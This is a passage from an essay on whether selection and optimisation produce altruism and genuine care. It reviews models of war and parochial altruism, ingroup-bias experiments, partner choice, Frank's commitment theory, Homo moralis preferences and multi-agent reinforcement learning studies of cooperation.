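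War may help altruism evolve, according to *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007). Choi and Bowles simulated twenty groups with 26 members in each generation, numbers chosen to resemble human life before about 7,000 years ago. Each person was either altruistic or not, and either tolerant or "parochial", meaning hostile to other groups. Altruists gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 for the whole group to share. Tolerant people gained from peaceful dealings with tolerant outsiders, and parochial people went without those gains. Only parochial altruists fought. A quarter of each generation moved to a random group, which kept the groups similar and so made altruism harder to sustain.

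The more parochial members two groups had, the more likely they were to be hostile when they met. Hostility turned into war with a probability equal to the gap between their shares of fighters, since evenly matched groups tend to avoid fighting. For example, hostile groups with a gap of 20 percentage points had a one in five chance of war. A war killed 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger group won, it also killed half of the survivors on the losing side, and the winners' children took the empty places.

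Altruism and hostility to outsiders could spread together, but neither could spread alone. Altruists without hostility lost out inside their groups, and so did hostile people who would not fight. The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, about two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. In the peaceful state, most people were tolerant and selfish, about 4% were parochial altruists, and 24% of meetings were hostile. A switch from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

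In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. Choi and Bowles cite evidence that the real figure for early humans was more than three times as high, so their result does not require an implausible amount of killing. They also say that nobody has found the genes their model assumes.

Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, looked more closely at the death rate, using the usable figures from fifteen archaeological studies and eight studies of recent hunter-gatherers. On average, war caused 14% of adult deaths, but the figures ranged from none at Gobero in Niger to 46% at one cemetery in Nubia. The average is uncertain because there are so few sites and the range is so wide, and anthropologists still disagree about how old war is.

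In Bowles's model, a group that loses a war disappears and the winner splits in two to replace it. Suppose 28% of groups fight in each generation, so that 14% of people die in war. Suppose also that a rise of 10 percentage points in a group's share of altruists raises its chance of winning by 5 points, that groups have thirty members, and that 8% of all genetic variation lies between groups. Under these conditions, selection favours an altruistic trait even if it lowers its bearer's reproductive success by up to about 3%. If selection acted only within groups, a trait with a 3% disadvantage would fall from 90% of the population to 10% in roughly 150 generations.

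Rusch (2014), in *The evolutionary interplay of intergroup conflict and altruism in humans*, warned that such models may contain less altruism than they appear to. Fighters may benefit directly from victory, and the assumptions about how often groups fight and what happens to the losers may make group members close relatives. For example, when one group's children fill two territories, many people across both share recent ancestors. Part of the apparent sacrifice for the group would then be self-interest or help for kin.

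Choi and Bowles had anticipated the point about self-interest. In their simulations, the fighters' extra risk of death far outweighed their share of the gains. Choi and Bowles also made mating and migration random, so that close kin did not seek each other out. That does not fully answer the point about relatedness, because people can be related to neighbours they did not choose.

### Favouritism without war

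Bias towards one's own group can also evolve where groups never fight. In 2006, the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod modelled agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent had one of four colours, one rule for treating neighbours of its own colour and another for those of other colours. Helping a neighbour lowered the helper's chance of reproducing by 1 percentage point and raised the neighbour's by 3. Offspring settled in adjacent squares and usually inherited their parent's colour and rules.

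The two rules allow four strategies, which Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev call ethnocentric, selfish, traitorous and humanitarian. Ethnocentric agents help only their own colour, traitorous agents help only other colours, and humanitarian agents help everyone. After 2,000 rounds, about three quarters of the agents in Hammond and Axelrod's model were ethnocentric. The colours meant nothing in themselves, but a neighbour of the same colour was more likely to be a relative with the same rules.

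When Bausch (2015) removed the groups from the model in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, even more cooperation evolved, so cooperation did not generally require bias. It seems to have come from agents living beside their relatives, and the colours gave them a way to limit it. Hammond and Axelrod did find that ethnocentrism could be necessary when helping greatly reduced the helper's chance of reproducing.

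### Love of insiders and hatred of outsiders

If rivalry between groups made us altruistic, it may have selected for kindness to insiders together with hostility to outsiders. That would be a serious problem for the larger argument, which needs a disposition to care about everyone. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, the altruists lose without this hostility. Experiments can test whether living people have both motives together.

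Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv designed a game in 2008 to separate the two motives. They put people in two groups of three and gave each person tokens to keep or contribute. A token was worth 2 units to someone who kept it. Contributing it to one common fund gave 1 unit to each of the three members of the contributor's group. Contributing it to the other fund did the same and also took 1 unit from each member of the other group. Both funds helped the contributor's group equally at the same personal cost, so the only reason to choose the harmful one was to leave the outsiders worse off.

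Almost all contributions went to the harmless fund. When group members could talk beforehand, they gave more to each other but did no more harm to the other group. In a version where the harmful fund was the only way to help their own group, people did contribute to it. They were apparently willing to hurt outsiders as a side effect of helping their group, although few would pay just to hurt them.

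These laboratory groups were temporary and had no past injuries to avenge. In an experiment in Papua New Guinea that Choi and Bowles describe, people could pay to punish someone who had treated another person ungenerously. They punished more severely when the offender belonged to a different language group and the victim to their own. Hostility may therefore depend on a history between groups, or on someone having wronged an insider.

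*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed nearly twenty studies of real wars, with data from more than forty countries. People who had experienced more wartime violence tended to take a larger part in community life and to behave more cooperatively towards people around them. Some evidence suggested that the change was greater towards their own group, so Bauer and colleagues cautioned that it need not promote wider peace. It is hard to tell whether violence caused the change, because violence does not strike at random and those who survive and stay may differ from those who die or leave. These changes also happened within people's lifetimes, so they are evidence about learning and not about genetic selection.

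Together, the findings suggest that people can love their group without hating another. But helping only one's own group can do harm even when nobody hates anyone. A soldier may fight purely to protect his friends, and De Dreu and colleagues (2022) argue that cooperation limited to one's own group can intensify conflict between groups.

### Exploiters inside the group

The third enemy is the monkey that eats the troop's fruit and never defends its land. In the two-troop example, each selfish monkey had one more offspring than an altruist in the same troop, which caused the whole loss of 0.16 inside the troops. If the troops halved this advantage, for instance by keeping shirkers away from the best fruit, the loss would fall to 0.08. Restraining exploiters therefore makes altruism easier to sustain, whatever the outcome of wars with other groups.

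The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that hunter-gatherer bands do this by combining against anyone who tries to dominate. They begin with ridicule and disobedience, and may escalate to exile or execution. No single member has to be stronger than the bully, but enough of them must act together, so the problem resembles guarding the tree.

Even a purely destructive member of a group can help cooperation survive. De Jaegher and Hoyer mention a model that has cooperators, defectors and a third type of player who damages the others and gains nothing from it. Some cooperation persists in that population, apparently because the damage works as punishment.

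Unlike an eagle or a rival troop, an exploiter belongs to the community whose disposition is in question. A troop that unites against an exploiter becomes kinder to most of its members by being harsh to one of them, so this route, like reputation, favours conditional kindness.

### When the enemy is gone

If the eagle leaves the island, guarding the tree takes effort and brings no benefit, so the monkeys should stop. Stopping is harmless in itself, because nothing threatens the tree any more. It matters more whether they will keep helping one another in other ways.

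Experiments with microbes suggest that some partnerships last only as long as the hardship. Solar Daily reports that the physicist Jeff Gore and colleagues grew two strains that depended on each other in hard conditions. As the researchers made conditions easier, the relationship passed through several stages and stopped being mutually beneficial.

Alliances between human groups can be just as temporary. Many studies have found that hostile groups begin to like each other when they face a common enemy, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. It recounts that in 1985 Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help the United States against an attack from outer space, and Gorbachev said it would. The two countries had fought on the same side against Nazi Germany but became rivals within a few years of its defeat.

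In Choi and Bowles's simulation, war favours altruists who are hostile to outsiders. Peace removes that advantage, and selection inside groups then works against altruists. The people who flourish in peacetime are tolerant but selfish. They deal amicably with outsiders because they profit from it, but they make no sacrifices for anyone. Tolerant altruists, who come closest to the universal care that the argument needs, remain rare in both war and peace.

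Dispositions can nevertheless outlast the conditions that produced them. Bauer and colleagues found that people remained more cooperative years after the violence ended. Choi and Bowles also note that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders, which their genetic model leaves out. Selection is also slow. At the 3% reproductive disadvantage in the earlier example, an altruistic trait would take nearly 4,000 years to fall from 90% of the population to 10%. An observer who found kind monkeys on a peaceful island would need to know the island's history to tell whether peace was sustaining their kindness or slowly eroding it.

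## Why selection might produce caring and not just cooperative behaviour

The second premise is that optimisation makes agents care about others as well as cooperate, so its defenders have to explain what a caring monkey gains over one that calculates its own advantage each time. A caring monkey helps even when helping leaves it worse off, so selection can favour caring only if it brings some other advantage that outweighs those losses.

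### Feelings that others can read

In 1987 the economist Robert Frank asked whether a purely self-interested agent would choose to have a conscience if it could. He thought it might, provided others could tell it had one.

Suppose two monkeys can raid a distant fruit tree if one climbs while the other watches for eagles. The climber can't see whether the lookout stays at its post. A calculating lookout would wander off to eat, so no monkey that understands this will climb for it, and it never gets a share of the fruit. Promising to stay would not help, because it would have no reason to keep the promise. A monkey that would feel miserable about deserting a companion would stay. If others can recognise this from its face or voice, they will climb for it. It misses the food it could have eaten by wandering off, but it gains more from its share of the fruit.

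The feeling works as a commitment because it stops the monkey from taking an option that would otherwise tempt it. The visible sign must be hard to produce without the feeling, or calculating monkeys would copy it. Frank therefore focused on signs that people can't easily control, such as blushing and the movements of certain facial muscles.

In an experiment published in 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk for up to half an hour before they played a single prisoner's dilemma in private. The players predicted one another's choices better than chance, though they made many mistakes. Some had been free to promise to cooperate, so they may have been judging promises as well as character.

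Frank's theory also explains less attractive feelings. Thieves will avoid a monkey known to fly into a rage and retaliate even if it gets badly hurt. If others can read feelings, selection favours any feeling that it is useful to be known for, not only care.

### Being chosen as a partner

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber put more weight on competition for partners in *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013). Suppose two monkeys can gather ten fruits together, and each could easily find another partner willing to split them evenly. If one offers the other only three, it will soon have no partner. The folk theorem allowed an older monkey to keep a younger one in an unfair bargain, but that younger monkey couldn't leave for another partner. When agents can leave, selection favours dividing the gains fairly.

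This still doesn't explain why a monkey should be fair when nobody is looking. One possible reason is that it can't be sure it is unobserved. Suppose a good partnership is worth 20 units, as it was for the two tit-for-tat players who met ten times on average, and that cheating once brings 1 extra unit but ends the partnership if anyone finds out. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. A monkey that can't estimate such small risks may do better by never cheating, and not wanting to cheat is the most dependable way to avoid it. Sterelny and Fraser (2017) make this point in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, writing that "it is worth being good to seem good."

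But the motive that partner choice favours could be a sense of fairness, which a monkey might have without affection for its partner. Partner choice also rewards generosity mainly towards those who have something to offer. A monkey too badly injured to forage again is no use as a partner. Its companions might still gain by looking after it while others watch, but that depends on whether the others admire such care.

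### The cost of working everything out

A monkey that decides by calculation also has a lot to work out. Even in a troop of thirty, a monkey could belong to more than 500 million different coalitions, because each of the other 29 may be in or out. Its best choice depends on which coalitions are likely to form and who will desert them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Philip Kitcher begins his account of the origins of morality by imagining early humans living in mixed groups of adults, much as chimpanzees and bonobos do. The weaker members, including young animals that have just left their mothers' care, need allies to compete for resources but can't work out which alliances will serve them best. An animal that responds to another's needs can form an alliance without working this out. Kitcher considers this early altruism real but fragile, and he goes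 on to explain how people came to govern themselves by rules.

Sterelny and Fraser make a similar point about later human societies. Once people had to coordinate the division of labour, property and family duties, they could no longer settle every question as it arose. They came to rely on default patterns of behaviour and resented anyone who departed from them. Sterelny and Fraser call the resulting commitment "ballistic", a term they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, because, like a thrown stone, it can't be corrected at every moment. People feel guilt or indignation without first deciding whether it would benefit them. These feelings sometimes work against their interests, but rarely enough that selection still favoured them.

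A habit would save just as much calculation as caring does, however, and a monkey could habitually feed its neighbour without caring whether the neighbour was well. Caring has an advantage when circumstances change. The habit produces the same act every time, whereas a monkey that wants its neighbour to be well can feed it when it is hungry, pull it out of a hole or leave it alone to sleep. So the need to limit calculation favours caring most clearly in animals that are clever enough to find new ways of helping but can't foresee all the consequences for themselves.

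### From parental care to wider concern

These three explanations concern the benefits of caring. The primatologist Frans de Waal and the psychologist Stephanie Preston proposed an account of its origin. Young mammals depend on their mothers for milk, warmth and protection, so females that responded quickly to signs of hunger, cold or danger reared more offspring than indifferent ones. In a 2002 article, Preston and de Waal suggested that seeing another animal in some state automatically activates the observer's own representations of that state. An infant's distress would therefore distress its mother and prompt her to act.

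Once this mechanism exists, other animals can set it off. A wounded companion makes some of the same sounds as a frightened infant. De Waal argued that concern could spread in this way from offspring to mates, friends and eventually strangers. He also argued that the motive can be independent of the evolutionary reason for it. People want sex even when they don't want children, and they can likewise want to comfort someone without expecting anything in return.

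In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson also looked to parental care for evidence of psychological altruism. They compared an imaginary parent that wants its child to be well with one that wants only its own pleasure and helps because it believes the child's recovery will please it. The second parent fails the child whenever that belief is missing or an easier pleasure is available, so selection should favour the first, or at least a parent with both motives. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that selection could have made the selfish parent's belief unshakeable, which would make the two parents equally reliable. Sober and Wilson's argument therefore makes psychological altruism plausible but does not prove it.

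Experiments with voles offer some support for a link with parental care. In 2016 James Burkett, de Waal and colleagues separated pairs of prairie voles, gave one of each pair mild electric shocks out of the other's sight, and then reunited them. The unstressed voles groomed their stressed companions more than usual. This extra grooming disappeared when the researchers blocked oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and bonding, from acting in one region of the brain. Meadow voles, which don't form lasting pairs, didn't groom their stressed companions more than usual.

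In one experiment, prairie voles comforted mates and other familiar animals but not strangers. Their own stress rose when they met a stressed companion, so they may have groomed the companion to calm themselves. This explanation resembles the theory of sympathy that Darwin rejected. The result is better evidence for a shared mechanism than for a wish for the other's good.

Selection can also narrow a caring response that is triggered too broadly. Reed warblers will feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size, because its calls and open mouth set off their urge to feed. The warblers lose their own brood as a result, and many birds that cuckoos parasitise have evolved to recognise and throw out foreign eggs. If caring for outsiders reduced a monkey's reproductive success and brought no benefit in return, selection would tend to make its sympathy more discriminating. The parental account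 therefore explains how care for non-relatives could begin, but partner choice or something like it is needed to explain why such care lasts.

### A model in which preferences evolve

In the models in earlier sections, each agent had a strategy, such as helping or refusing. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, let preferences evolve instead. An agent may be selfish, generous, spiteful or concerned with fairness. Agents from a large population meet in pairs, and each acts on its own preferences but cannot observe its partner's. Their behaviour determines their reproductive success, and therefore which preferences spread.

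The preferences that resist invasion combine two aims. The agent maximises

(1 − *k*) × its own payoff + *k* × the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does.

An agent with *k* = 0 is purely selfish, while one with *k* = 1 follows something like Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everybody to follow. The stable value of *k* equals the assortativity of matching, which here means the probability that a rare new type is paired with its own kind. This probability is one half for siblings who inherit their preferences from either parent at random.

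In the monkeys' dilemma, helping gives the receiver 3 and takes 1 from the giver. The table shows how such an agent values its options.

| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **It helps** | 2 | 3*k* − 1 |
| **It refuses** | 3 − 3*k* | 0 |

In both columns, helping is the better choice if *k* is greater than one third and the worse choice if *k* is smaller. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold, with relatedness in place of *k*.

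Suppose *k* is one half, so that everybody helps and earns 2. A rare selfish monkey meets another like itself half the time and gets 0, and meets a helper half the time and gets 3, so it averages 1.5. It leaves fewer offspring than the helpers, even though it earns more than every helper it meets. If *k* is one quarter instead, everybody refuses and earns 0, while a rare monkey that helps averages −0.25. In each case, a rare newcomer can't do better than by behaving as the residents do.

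An agent can have a different *k* for each kind of interaction. Alger and Weibull give the example of business students who find partners after graduating. Suppose classes have a hundred students, half of all partnerships are between classmates, and a new teacher changes the values of forty students in one class. The value of *k* is then about 0.2, which is too low for cooperation in a dilemma like the monkeys'. If graduates can tell who was in their class, Alger and Weibull's formula gives a *k* of about 0.39 between classmates and zero between people from different classes. Recognising classmates would therefore make cooperation possible, but only within the class.

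If matching is completely random, *k* is zero and selfishness is stable. Alger and Weibull note that this agrees with earlier results by Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) for populations where preferences are hidden. Selfishness is stable because a rare carer almost always meets selfish agents, who can't tell that it cares and so don't treat it any better. In these models, selection can favour caring only if partners can detect it or carers tend to meet one another.

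People seem better placed to recognise each other's preferences than to interact mainly with like-minded people. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, compared the theory based on hidden preferences with evidence from other species and found the fit "mixed at best". Humans are presumably the only species with morality, but the genetic structure of their populations is not unusual. Their morality extends to people they are not related to, and they are typically better than other animals at working out what others want. These facts fit poorly with the hidden-preferences theory and rather well with Frank's, though culture may give humans ways of meeting like-minded people that other animals lack.

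### Following a rule and caring about someone

Alger and Weibull's agent chooses partly by considering what would happen if everyone did as it does. An ordinary altruist, in their sense, instead adds some fraction of its partner's payoff to its own. In the monkeys' dilemma, the altruist also helps if that fraction is greater than one third, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart.

They lead to different choices in an example that Alger and Weibull credit to Ariel Rubinstein, adapted here to the island. Two monkeys can get fruit if one shakes a branch and the other catches what falls. The catcher gets 2 and the shaker 1, but they get nothing if both do the same job. In one troop, every monkey always catches, so nobody eats. A newcomer that cares about its partner will shake the branch, and so will a selfish one, because 1 is better than 0. But a newcomer with *k* = 1 will choose a job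 at random, since nobody would eat if everyone always shook. Its partner gets 1 on average, instead of the 2 it would get with a selfish newcomer.

If selection favoured this rule-follower over the altruist, it would produce something that resembles moral principle but not the care that the second premise requires. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen have twice challenged the claim that selection favours the rule-follower. Their 2020 paper gave a counterexample to the theorem. In a game of joint effort, the supposedly stable agents always make an effort of 1.5 and earn 3.75, but a newcomer that chooses at random between 1.45 and 1.55 earns about 3.751 and can invade. The proposed repair restricts which newcomers the theorem covers. Akdeniz and colleagues also found that if agents may choose at random between actions, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, with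 a weight on the partner's payoff equal to the assortativity.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, accept that the theorem is correct as stated but argue that it depends on a loophole. In one of their 2020 examples, only the larger of two efforts counts, as when two monkeys keep watch. Each gets four times the greater effort minus the square of its own, and assortativity is one half. It is wasteful for both to work equally hard, so if each must pick a fixed level of effort, no level is an equilibrium for the rule-followers. That leaves no payoff to compare with a newcomer's. The theorem's definition of stability requires only that the rule-followers do better than newcomers in every equilibrium, so when there are no equilibria they count as stable automatically.

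The comparison becomes possible if the monkeys can vary their effort at random. Rule-followers then spread their efforts evenly between 1 and 2, and their average payoff is about 4.33. A newcomer that makes an effort of either 0.5 or 2.5, with equal probability, averages 4.75 and can invade. A population of ordinary altruists spreads its efforts between 0 and 3 and averages 5. The rule-follower does badly because it imagines its partner making the same effort, and so misses the benefit of one monkey working while the other rests.

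One can redefine the rule-follower as an agent that asks which random mixture of efforts everyone should use. No newcomer can do better than this redefined rule-follower. But Akdeniz and colleagues prove that ordinary altruists can also settle on any behaviour it can settle on, which removes most of the contrast between the two.

Altruists and rule-followers can still behave differently. Suppose two monkeys get 1 each if they meet at a poor tree, 3 each if they meet at a rich one, and nothing if they go to different trees. Altruists who always meet at the poor tree are stuck, because a monkey that goes to the rich tree alone helps nobody. Rule-followers with *k* above one third would leave the poor tree, since they consider what would happen if everyone did. They could replace the altruists, although altruists who started at the rich tree would stay there too. A population of altruists can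 therefore still need a shared rule to reach a better arrangement.

The critique makes the second premise more plausible, because it shows that selection can favour agents who act as if their partners' payoffs mattered to them. The words "as if" are needed because these preferences describe choices. *Altruism and morality* (2025) observes that leading promoters of this approach deliberately set aside motivation and look at behaviour. The payoffs are measured in reproductive success, so an altruist in the model would rather its neighbour have many young than be happy. The weight it gives to others equals the assortativity, which is one half for siblings and zero for strangers who meet at random.

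### Faked concern and psychopathy

If others reward care, agents can gain by faking it. Alger and Weibull's model excludes this, because its agents can't choose their partners or imitate one another. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Frank worked through an example in which agents can do both, and the monkeys' payoffs give a similar result. Suppose a caring monkey can give up 0.5 of its payoff to study possible partners and be certain of finding another carer. It gets 2 from cooperating, which leaves 1.5. If it pairs up at random instead, its average payoff is 3*h* − 1, where *h* is the share of monkeys that care.

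The two choices are equally good when five monkeys in six care. If carers are more common than that, studying partners is not worth the effort, so fakers can exploit them and increase. If carers are less common, they study their partners and pair up with one another, which leaves the fakers with only each other. The population therefore tends towards a mixture with about 17% fakers. Making partners easier to judge reduces the share of fakers, but that share never falls to zero as long as judging takes some effort.

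The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that some human psychopathy might be a minority strategy of this kind. People with psychopathy show little guilt or empathic concern and are often manipulative. Common estimates put them at around 1% of adults. On Mealey's account, the strategy succeeds while it is rare and fails as it becomes common, because other people grow more careful. Critics argue that psychopathy may instead be a disorder caused by harmful mutations or bad conditions early in life. Psychopathic traits are partly heritable, which fits either view, and there is little good evidence on whether they increase reproductive success.

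If Mealey is right, the same process that makes most agents care also preserves a few who don't. The second premise would then hold for most of a population but not all. Even if psychopathy is a disorder, Frank's example shows that selection could sustain other kinds of uncaring agents.

Psychopathy also seems to involve a weak disposition to empathise, not just a weak ability. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned the brains of convicted offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands caressing, hurting or rejecting one another. Brain regions that are active when people have such experiences themselves responded less in the offenders than in other men. The difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling. The offenders could apparently empathise to some degree when asked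 but did not do so spontaneously, a combination that would be useful to a skilled faker.

### Whether empathy needs feeling

Empathy helps a troop survive because it leads one animal to detect another's need and respond to it, and the animal may not need to feel anything to do this. In 2009 Elise Nowbahari, Karen Hollis and colleagues partly buried live ants in sand and tied them down with nylon thread. Other ants dug away the sand and bit at the thread to try to free their nestmates, but they did not do this for ants from another colony. It is unknown whether ants feel anything during a rescue, but the rescue would be just as effective if they felt nothing.

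Selection acts on what animals do, which makes it hard to explain felt concern by selection. If two monkeys always behaved the same way but only one of them felt for its companions, they would leave the same number of offspring, and selection could not favour either.

A defender can reply that animals need some mechanism to produce their behaviour, and that in mammals this may be feeling. Mammals already had pain and fear to protect themselves. If Preston and de Waal are right, an observer uses its own representation of distress to register another's, so empathy could evolve from an existing system without requiring a separate one. Feeling has a further role in Frank's theory, because an involuntary feeling that shows on the face is harder to fake than a decision. But his theory requires only an involuntary link between the sign and the later behaviour, and a creature that felt nothing might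 have that link.

The agents in the larger argument are sentient by definition, but they may not help each other because they care. A monkey that feels hunger and fear might free a trapped companion as automatically as an ant may. If mammals help because they feel for others, that could be an accident of their ancestry. Optimisation with a different starting point, such as programs that learn from rewards, might produce the same helping behaviour without any feeling for others.

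## What happens when artificial agents are optimised together

Researchers can put learning programs in a simulated world with limited food and see how they treat one another. The usual method is multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each program, or agent, observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number called a reward, such as 1 for eating an apple. In the simplest versions, the agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and corrects these estimates after it acts. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. All the agents learn at the same time, so each one's surroundings change as the others learn.

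Selection makes a strategy more or less common in a population, whereas reinforcement learning changes what a single agent does. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that a reinforcement learner also needs to know only its own rewards, while many evolutionary models assume that agents copy whoever earns more, which requires knowing what others earn.

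An early experiment in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) tested how scarcity affects agents trained together. Two agents collected apples that grew back after a delay. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earned no reward, so its only use was to remove a competitor. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often where apples grew back slowly and where removed agents stayed out for longer.

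In a second game, two wolves hunted one prey, and if one caught it while the other was nearby, both got a reward. The wolves learnt to hunt together more often when the shared reward was larger. This fits the earlier finding from bacteria that the effect of scarcity depends on what is scarce. Hunting together brought the wolves a larger reward, but holding fire in the first game did not make the apples grow any faster.

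The designers fixed the rewards in both games, but *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) let selection change them. Five agents at a time played games in which they collected apples from a shared supply. In one game, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earned them nothing. Each agent learnt from the apples it ate plus an inner reward, which a small neural network calculated from how well all five agents were doing. Selection changed these networks more slowly than the agents learnt. It could therefore produce agents whose reward rose when others did well.

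In theory, altruism will not evolve this way if agents meet at random. The *Homo moralis* theorem implies the same when preferences are hidden. Wang and colleagues therefore compared random matching with two alternatives. In one, a matchmaker ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped similar agents together. In the other, all five players in a game shared the same inner-reward network, whose success depended on their combined score. They report that cooperative tendencies evolved when they structured selection suitably.

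Much of the result depended on that structure. Players who share a network have the same inner rewards, so selection can act only on differences between groups. This removes the selection within groups that worked against altruists in the two-troop example. The experiment shows that selection can produce an inner reward that favours cooperation, but the researchers supplied conditions that would have to arise on their own in natural populations.

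### When self-interest is enough

Cooperation can also arise among learners that have no inner reward for helping. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows when this happens. The key quantity is the discount factor, γ, which measures how much an agent values future rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward in the next round counts for 90% as much as the same reward now.

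In the earlier example, two monkeys can each give up 1 to provide the other with 3. If they play only once, both learn to refuse. If they keep meeting, they can settle on the strategy of repeating a move that went well and changing one that went badly. If both have been helping and one refuses, it gets 3 in that round. Its partner then refuses too, so both get nothing in the next round, after which both go back to helping. Two rounds of helping would have been worth 2 + 2γ, which is more than 3 if γ is above one half. In general, helping is better if γ > *c*/(*b* − *c*), where *b* is the benefit and *c* the cost.

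Tit-for-tat did well under selection, but it is not stable among these learners. An agent that meets a tit-for-tat player stops copying its partner and learns to help every time if it values the future enough, or never to help if it doesn't.

Reputation can also support cooperation, but only if agents value the future enough. Nowak's condition for *q*, the probability of knowing a partner's reputation, becomes γ*q* > *c*/*b*, where γ is the weight agents give to future payoffs. If γ is one half, a monkey has to know the reputation of more than two in three partners, rather than more than one in three.

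The threat of damage to a shared resource can sustain cooperation in place of a partner's retaliation. Geng and colleagues modelled two agents whose help was worth 5 to each other in a healthy environment and 2 in a damaged one. Any refusal to help damaged the environment, and it recovered only when both helped. Helping cost 1, and it was stable in both conditions if the discount factor γ was above one third. In larger groups, each agent has less influence on the outcome. With the values that Geng and colleagues used for a similar problem, their formula allows stable cooperation in groups of up to four.

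They checked these results by simulating each mechanism a hundred times. The agents began by defecting and learnt to cooperate, although in the group problem they did so less often in larger groups. The conditions favoured cooperation, because the agents valued future rewards almost as much as immediate ones (γ = 0.999). In the reputation simulation, the researchers also fixed the rule that agents refuse to help those with a bad reputation, so the agents only had to learn how to treat those with a good one.

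Mutual defection was often also stable, and agents escaped it partly by luck. Learners update their estimates from batches of experience, and smaller batches make those estimates more erratic. In a stag hunt that started with defection, agents learning from small batches soon began to cooperate, whereas those learning from large batches kept defecting. Two populations with identical rewards could therefore end up behaving differently because one learnt from larger batches.

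Agents can also cooperate because they have not learnt enough. In the one-shot dilemma, Geng and colleagues found that agents with high initial expectations could keep helping if they seldom tried anything else, even though refusing to help would have earned them more. This false cooperation disappeared when the agents tried other actions often enough.

Who interacts with whom affects cooperation among learning agents, as it does under selection. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) had 32 agents play prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours in a network, with a benefit five times the cost of cooperating. Agents cooperated more when they had fewer neighbours and when more links separated them from the rest of the population. In random networks, where each possible link had more than a one in five chance of existing,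 most runs ended with every agent defecting.

Son and colleagues then let agents choose partners. When agents saw only a partner's last move, being able to identify the partner as well reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions, because defectors could find agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. With five or ten past moves visible, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and identification no longer made a clear difference. In Frank's theory, agents benefit when others can recognise their good character, but here being recognisable also made them easier to exploit.

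This supports the first premise in the limited form that earlier sections reached, but not the second. A monkey's cooperation in the repeated game depends on its own future rewards. If γ falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the monkey no longer gains by helping, although its partner is as hungry as before.

### Building in trust or concern

Other researchers give agents something that makes cooperation easier to learn. *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) places one agent on each floor of a four-floor tower. A platform with four units of food starts at the top and stops at each floor, where the agent may eat up to two units. An agent's reward is the amount it eats, or −1 once it starves. After each round the agents move to random floors.

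If everyone eats two units, the top two agents eat all the food and the others get nothing. Since floors are assigned at random, each agent still averages one unit per round, the same as if all four shared equally. Sharing doesn't increase the average meal, but it protects agents from starving during a run of low floors.

Two standard learning methods failed to produce stable cooperation in the tower, but Chen and colleagues' method, Emergent Trust Learning, kept its success rate above 90%. It gives each agent a trust score between −1 and 1 that rises after good outcomes and falls after bad ones. Agents behave moderately and coordinate when their trust is high, and become defensive when it is low. When the researchers forced every agent to be greedy for the first 200 episodes, success was close to zero but passed 90% again after about 3,000 episodes.

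The agents received no reward for cooperating, but their designers had decided beforehand that trust should lead to moderation. In the main test, success was high throughout training, which suggests that the trust rule supplied much of the cooperation from the start. The method also added memory and a way of varying how often agents experiment, so the tower comparison can't show how much trust itself contributed. A separate test in a grid world compared the same learner with and without the trust-based method. Over 30 runs, agents using the method clashed less over food and left more food uneaten.

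Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, came closer to modelling empathy. Most artificial agents with social preferences receive others' rewards as data, whereas people have to judge how others are doing from what they can see. Here, each agent learnt to predict its own rewards, then applied that prediction to what it saw happen to another agent to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. The researchers built in preferences about these estimates, so that some agents gained when others did well and some lost when they were ahead of or behind others.

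One game put five agents in a locked room. The door opened only if three of them pulled a lever at the same moment, and each puller lost 1. Every agent standing at the open door gained 10, so the best possible total was 17, with three agents pulling and two leaving. Ordinary self-interested learners never learnt to pull the lever and scored nothing. The best versions of both preferences reached 17, but the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. Keeping a record of past gains, and giving less weight to further gains for agents who had been ahead, spread the burden more evenly, but the total fell to about a quarter of the maximum.

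The choice of preference mattered even more in a version of the cleaning game. Benevolent agents that could see the others' true rewards collected the most apples, about 1,530, but two of the five did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that disliked inequality and relied on their own estimates of the others' rewards collected about 12% fewer, and each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and got a fifth of the apples. Both groups cooperated, but few people would judge them equally fair.

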